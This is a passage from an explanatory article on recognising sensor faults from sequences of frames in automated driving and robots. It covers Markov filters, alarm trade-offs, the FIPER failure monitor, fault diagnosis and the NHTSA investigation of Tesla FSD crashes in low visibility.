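*Hardware faults that matter* (2022), which deals with errors in computing hardware, derives its window from the reaction time. It sets the critical time at about half a second, or 15 frames at 30 frames a second, and treats an error as persistent if it appears in at least ten of them. At ten frames a second, 15 frames would take 1.5 seconds, three times as long as intended.

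*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a case with a stopped car ahead and measures in frames how long detection can fail before a crash. The tracker's memory completely covers a gap of eight frames. After the ninth missed detection in a row, the tracker drops the car, and five more misses lead to a crash.

The danger in this case is 14 misses in a row, but detector tests usually measure the error rate per frame. Salay and colleagues connect the two with an expression that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence, and they let that probability differ between conditions such as clear weather and rain. For the earlier detector that misses 20% of frames, the probability of missing any given 14 frames in a row is about one in six billion if the misses are independent, and about 5% if they come in runs that last a second on average.

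## Recognising from the sequence that a sensor has failed

A system can use successive frames to estimate whether the sensor is working properly, as well as to estimate the scene. Several of the remedies described earlier depend on this. A Kalman filter can skip a bad frame, a network can give it a low weight, and a driving system can ignore a camera whose images arrive late, but only after the fault has been detected.

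The two estimates need different amounts of history. A van can move 20 metres in a second, whereas mud may stay on a lens for an hour, so frames that are too old to locate the van can still be good evidence about the lens. Some faults show only in a sequence. A frozen image looks normal on its own, but random noise makes any two images from a working camera differ slightly, so an exact repetition indicates a freeze. Mud on the lens stays in one place in the image while the road moves past it.

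### A filter for the sensor's state

The hidden Markov model is a common tool for recognising from a sequence of readings that a sensor has failed. In this model, the sensor is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. The sensor changes state with fixed probabilities, and each state makes certain readings more likely.

Suppose a camera is either healthy or faulty. In each frame, a healthy camera has a probability of 0.01 of becoming faulty, and a faulty one has a probability of 0.95 of staying faulty, so faults last 20 frames on average. Write b for the current belief, meaning the probability that the camera is faulty. Before the next frame arrives, the filter updates b for a possible change of state:

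b′ = 0.95 · b + 0.01 · (1 − b).

It then takes account of the frame through a likelihood ratio L, which is the probability of such a frame from a faulty camera divided by its probability from a healthy one:

new b = L · b′ / [L · b′ + (1 − b′)].

Suppose a simple blur check flags 50% of frames from a faulty camera and 10% of frames from a healthy one. A flagged frame has L = 5, and an unflagged frame has L = 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. After a long run of unflagged frames, the belief that the camera is faulty settles at about 0.01, which is the starting value in the table.

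| Frame | Belief before the frame | Belief after the frame |
|---|---|---|
| First flagged | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Second flagged | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Third flagged | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Then one unflagged | 0.68 | 0.54 |

One flagged frame is most likely a false alarm, but after three in a row a fault is more likely than not. A good frame after that lowers the probability of a fault, but the earlier flags still count as evidence.

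These numbers depend on how common faults are. The camera in this example is faulty a sixth of the time, which is a very high rate. If faults began only once in 100,000 frames, or about every three hours at ten frames a second, three flagged frames would raise the belief that the camera is faulty to only 0.0025, and it would take seven to raise it above one half.

The filter also assumes that the frames are independent once the camera's state is known. This assumption fails in a tunnel, where a healthy camera can produce thirty dark frames in a row. A filter that treats darkness as a sign of failure would count these frames as independent evidence and calculate a fault probability close to one, the same mistake as multiplying the evidence from a frozen image. Adding a third state for "healthy camera, dark scene" could help if some measurement distinguishes it from a failing camera.

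### False alarms against delay

The cost of waiting for more evidence is easiest to calculate for a cruder rule that raises an alarm after k flagged frames in a row. If each frame is flagged with probability p, the average number of frames until the alarm is

E(k) = [E(k − 1) + 1] / p, with E(0) = 0,

because after k − 1 flagged frames the next one either completes the run or sends the count back to zero. With the same blur check and ten frames a second, the averages are as follows.

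| Flagged frames needed | Healthy camera: time to a false alarm | Faulty camera: time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | 11 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 3 | 1.9 minutes | 1.4 seconds |
| 4 | 19 minutes | 3.0 seconds |
| 5 | 3.1 hours | 6.2 seconds |

Each extra frame required makes false alarms ten times rarer and roughly doubles the delay. The last two rows are of little use for the faults in this example, which last two seconds on average and would often end before the alarm. A better check makes false alarms rarer and detection faster. If it flagged 90% of faulty frames and 2% of healthy ones, requiring two flagged frames in a row would give a false alarm every four minutes and detect a fault in about a quarter of a second.

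The right threshold depends on how the system responds to an alarm. If failing to react to a fault is nine times as bad as reacting to a healthy camera, the system should react once the belief exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. In the worked example, that happens at the second flagged frame. The threshold could be low for driving slightly slower, which does little harm if the camera is healthy, but it needs to be much higher for handing control to an unprepared driver.

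### Fog, mud and raindrops

Roy, Aggarwal and Yin (2026), in *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention*, tested such a filter on recordings from vehicles in bad weather and off-road, and on images from cameras with dirty lenses. Their model has four states: nominal, degrading, faulted and recovering. It uses three measurements that are quick to compute: the sharpness of the image, the spread of its brightness values, and the share of tracked points that survive from one frame to the next. This share falls when something covers the lens. Each measurement has its own filter, and the method uses the highest of the three beliefs.

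The filter raised balanced accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points on every recording with faults, compared with judging each frame separately. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty frames recognised as faulty and the share of healthy frames recognised as healthy, so guessing gives 50%. When Roy and colleagues injected faults with a known start, balanced accuracy was 85% to 89%, and the filter recognised the faults three to six frames after they began. At ten frames a second, that delay would be 0.3 to 0.6 seconds.

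Part of this gain is less certain because the images of dirty lenses come from a dataset that is not continuous video. The filter treated these images as successive, although they may have been taken at unrelated moments. The fog and night recordings are real sequences, but they show weather and darkness more than sensor faults.

The filter's output determined which of four object detectors to run, ranging from slow and accurate to fast and less accurate. Smoothing reduced switching between detectors in fog, at night and with dirty lenses, but increased it in rain. Raindrops flickered across the view too quickly for the filter, so its output indicated a lasting fault.

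The two-state filter above shows how this can happen. If each raindrop spoils two frames and three clear frames follow before the next drop, the belief peaks at 0.34 with the first drop, 0.69 with the second and 0.86 with the third, because there are too few clear frames between drops to bring it back down. A system that then ignored the camera would discard three good frames in every five. Roy and colleagues conclude that the smoothing should match the time scale of the fault. This is hard to do for a camera exposed to both rain and mud, unless the model has a separate state for each.

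A waiting rule sets how long the system must keep a setting before it may switch again. When the rate of faults varied over time, a waiting time derived from the model let the system react 1.6 frames after a fault began, compared with 6.6 frames for a fixed waiting rule, but it caused about 30% more switching. When the rate was steady, the two rules performed alike.

It is less clear whether a better estimate of the camera's health improved the system as a whole. A better estimate helped the detector finish on time only when Roy and colleagues made the computing load rise together with the faults. They found no such link between load and faults in 24 tests on unaltered recordings.

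### How far back a robot's monitor should look

A monitor can also watch for signs that the whole system is about to fail, without identifying the cause. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) built FIPER, a monitor for robots that plan short sequences of actions from camera images. They tested it on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair, and provoked failures by changing the objects or their positions. They did not corrupt the sensors, so the results concern the monitor's use of evidence over time, not its ability to recognise a broken camera.

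FIPER calculates two scores at each planning step. The first measures how unfamiliar the images are. A small network learns to imitate the outputs of a fixed random network on images from successful runs, and a large difference between their outputs on a new image indicates that it is unlike the images from those runs. The second score measures how much the robot's plans vary when it samples many for the same situation. FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

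With a one-step window, the monitor flagged most successful runs as failures and raised the alarm only slightly earlier. Adding up scores from the start of the run could raise accuracy but delayed the alarm considerably. Römer and colleagues attribute much of that gain in accuracy to failed runs lasting longer, which makes their totals larger. A monitor that relies on a run's length to detect failure cannot give an early warning. The sliding window was a compromise, although they chose its length, from 1 to 50 steps, using results on the same tasks.

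The alarm rule involves the same trade-off. The table shows averages over the five tasks, with alarm time as a share of the maximum run length. The calibrated band is a threshold designed to limit false alarms over a whole run, while the step-by-step threshold treats each moment separately.

| Alarm if | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
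| Both scores are high | Calibrated band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Step by step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score is high | Calibrated band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either score is high | Step by step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The monitor in the last row is nearly useless because it flags almost every run immediately. Römer and colleagues prefer the one in the second row, which scored best on a measure that rewards early detection, but a robot that stopped in a third of its successful runs would be of limited use in a factory.

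The thresholds come from 10 to 50 successful runs per task, with no examples of failure. For the calibrated band, this gives a mathematical limit on false alarms in new runs under familiar conditions. The limit doesn't cover the step-by-step threshold or runs under unfamiliar conditions, and no method set up without examples of failure can guarantee that it will catch a given share of failures.

### Telling one fault from another

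An alarm alone is not enough to determine how a system should respond. Turning the camera solves the problem if it is facing a blank wall, but not if it is damaged. Engineers often distinguish such cases by comparing several sensors. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs no spare sensor.

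The method first reduces the last few outputs of the perception system to a handful of test results, such as the number of landmarks found in the image. It then predicts the result of each test at the robot's current position, both with everything working and under each fault on a list, such as a damaged camera. It compares these predictions with the actual results to update the probability of each explanation. The robot can then choose a movement that will make the explanations easier to tell apart, with a penalty for leaving its planned path.

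Suppose a healthy camera would find 10 landmarks over a smooth plain and 100 over a field of craters, and a damaged one would find 8 and 40. If the counts vary with a standard deviation of 5, the standard measure of how well one observation separates two such explanations (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

(difference in expected counts)² / (2 · 5²).

It is 0.08 over the plain and 72 over the craters. One frame of the craters would therefore be enough to tell whether the sensor has failed, whereas even many frames of the plain would hardly be enough. More frames are a poor substitute for more informative ones, as with the robot that had to move before a second look at a door was much use.

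In the demonstration by Han and colleagues, a space robot exploring an asteroid adjusted its orientation in this way and correctly isolated faults caused by sensor damage, dynamic scenes and poor visibility. The method assumes that only one fault is present at a time. It requires an estimate of the robot's position and prior data on how each fault affects the tests, for instance from controlled experiments. If the position estimate comes from the suspect camera, the fault can distort the prediction used to detect it.

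### Offsets that no number of frames reveals

Some faults leave no trace in a sensor's own readings. Suppose a laser scanner measures distances with a constant offset b, so that y(t) = x(t) + b. Now imagine that everything were c metres farther away and the offset were c metres smaller. The readings would be

[x(t) + c] + (b − c) = x(t) + b,

exactly as before. Every frame is equally likely under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves a belief where it started. Ten million frames would be no more use than ten.

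An offset can be detectable when it begins. In the earlier Kalman filter example, where the scanner began to read 10 metres too far, the difference between reading and prediction would average 10 metres in the first faulty frame, then 5, 2.5 and 1.25, when about 1.4 metres is normal. A monitor would have two or three suspicious frames before the filter adjusted to the offset. There would be no such jump if someone knocked the scanner while the car was switched off, or if the readings drifted by 2 metres over an hour, which is 0.06 millimetres per frame.

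Knowledge of the world can help decide between explanations that fit the readings equally well. A scanner also measures the angle that a car ahead takes up, and the car's width is roughly that angle times its distance. If an offset adds 2 metres to every distance, a car 1.8 metres wide would appear 1.89 metres wide from 40 metres away and 2.16 metres wide from 10. A system that assumes objects keep their size can therefore detect the offset from the scanner's own frames. The same assumption does not expose a scaling fault. If every distance reads 5% too long, the car appears 1.89 metres wide at any distance, and the system would need to know its true width to detect the fault.

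A second sensor can also reveal a fault. If a radar measures 40 metres where the scanner measures 42, at least one of them is wrong, but finding out which requires a third sensor or a known distance. Two sensors on the same bent bracket can share an error, so agreement between them does not prove that either is right.

Han and colleagues cite the loss of the Japanese lunar lander Resilience in June 2025. Its laser range finder began to give false altitudes during the last few kilometres of the descent, causing the lander to hit the Moon hard.

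### Low-visibility crashes of Tesla cars

A US investigation of Tesla concerns whether cars on public roads detect when their cameras can no longer see well enough. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes the car but requires an attentive driver, and it relies only on cameras to see the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the investigation, engineering analysis EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

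In fog or airborne dust, as with a dirty lens, the car has to recognise that its images no longer show the road, although neither condition is strictly a sensor fault. Tesla introduced software to detect such conditions when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

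A late alert is of little use when a person has to take over. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 18 metres during a recognition lag of six frames at ten frames a second. If the driver then needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, the car travels another 90 metres. The delay from smoothing over a few frames would therefore matter much less than a failure to recognise the fog at all.

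In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the quantities that describe such a monitor, including the time from an obstruction coming into view to its recognition, the time from recognition to an alert, and the numbers of false and missed detections. NHTSA also asked what trade-offs Tesla observed when it tried to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause. It also asked about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

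#### Tesla's position

Tesla concluded, according to NHTSA, that a later update to the monitoring software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA's document closing the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), adds that Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability in April 2025 and said it eliminates the performance loss from glare. In September 2026, Tesla reported a success rate of over 98% in scenario tests, including tests in rain and fog, according to ecomento's *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (2026). That figure does not show whether the system recognised poor visibility in time in the tests it failed.

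In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that radar made the system worse by adding more noise than information. But in messages published in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he wrote that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, and that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice.

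Disagreement between a camera and a second sensor can help show whether the camera is working, even though a second sensor can make estimates of the scene less accurate, as the late camera images at Zoox did. Fog, dust and glare affect radar much less than they affect a camera, so if radar detects something moving ahead where the camera shows an empty road, that would be a reason to distrust the camera. A stationary radar echo would be weaker evidence, because it might come from a bridge or a road sign.

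#### Where the case stands

Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) explains that an engineering analysis is required before NHTSA can seek a recall. Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about driver alerts and false detections. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

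We can't tell from the case whether combining frames helped or harmed these cars, because Tesla has not published how FSD uses past frames. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the company's explanations of how FSD works in reduced visibility secret permanently. We also can't tell from the crashes how often the monitoring software fails. NHTSA selected them because something had gone wrong, and it suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

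NHTSA's summary does not give the number of crashes in which FSD detected a vehicle and then lost it, or the number in which it never detected the vehicle. The difference matters because earlier frames contained evidence of a lost vehicle, which better memory or prediction might have preserved. If FSD never detected the vehicle, there may have been nothing to remember, and only an earlier warning, a lower speed or another sensor could have helped.
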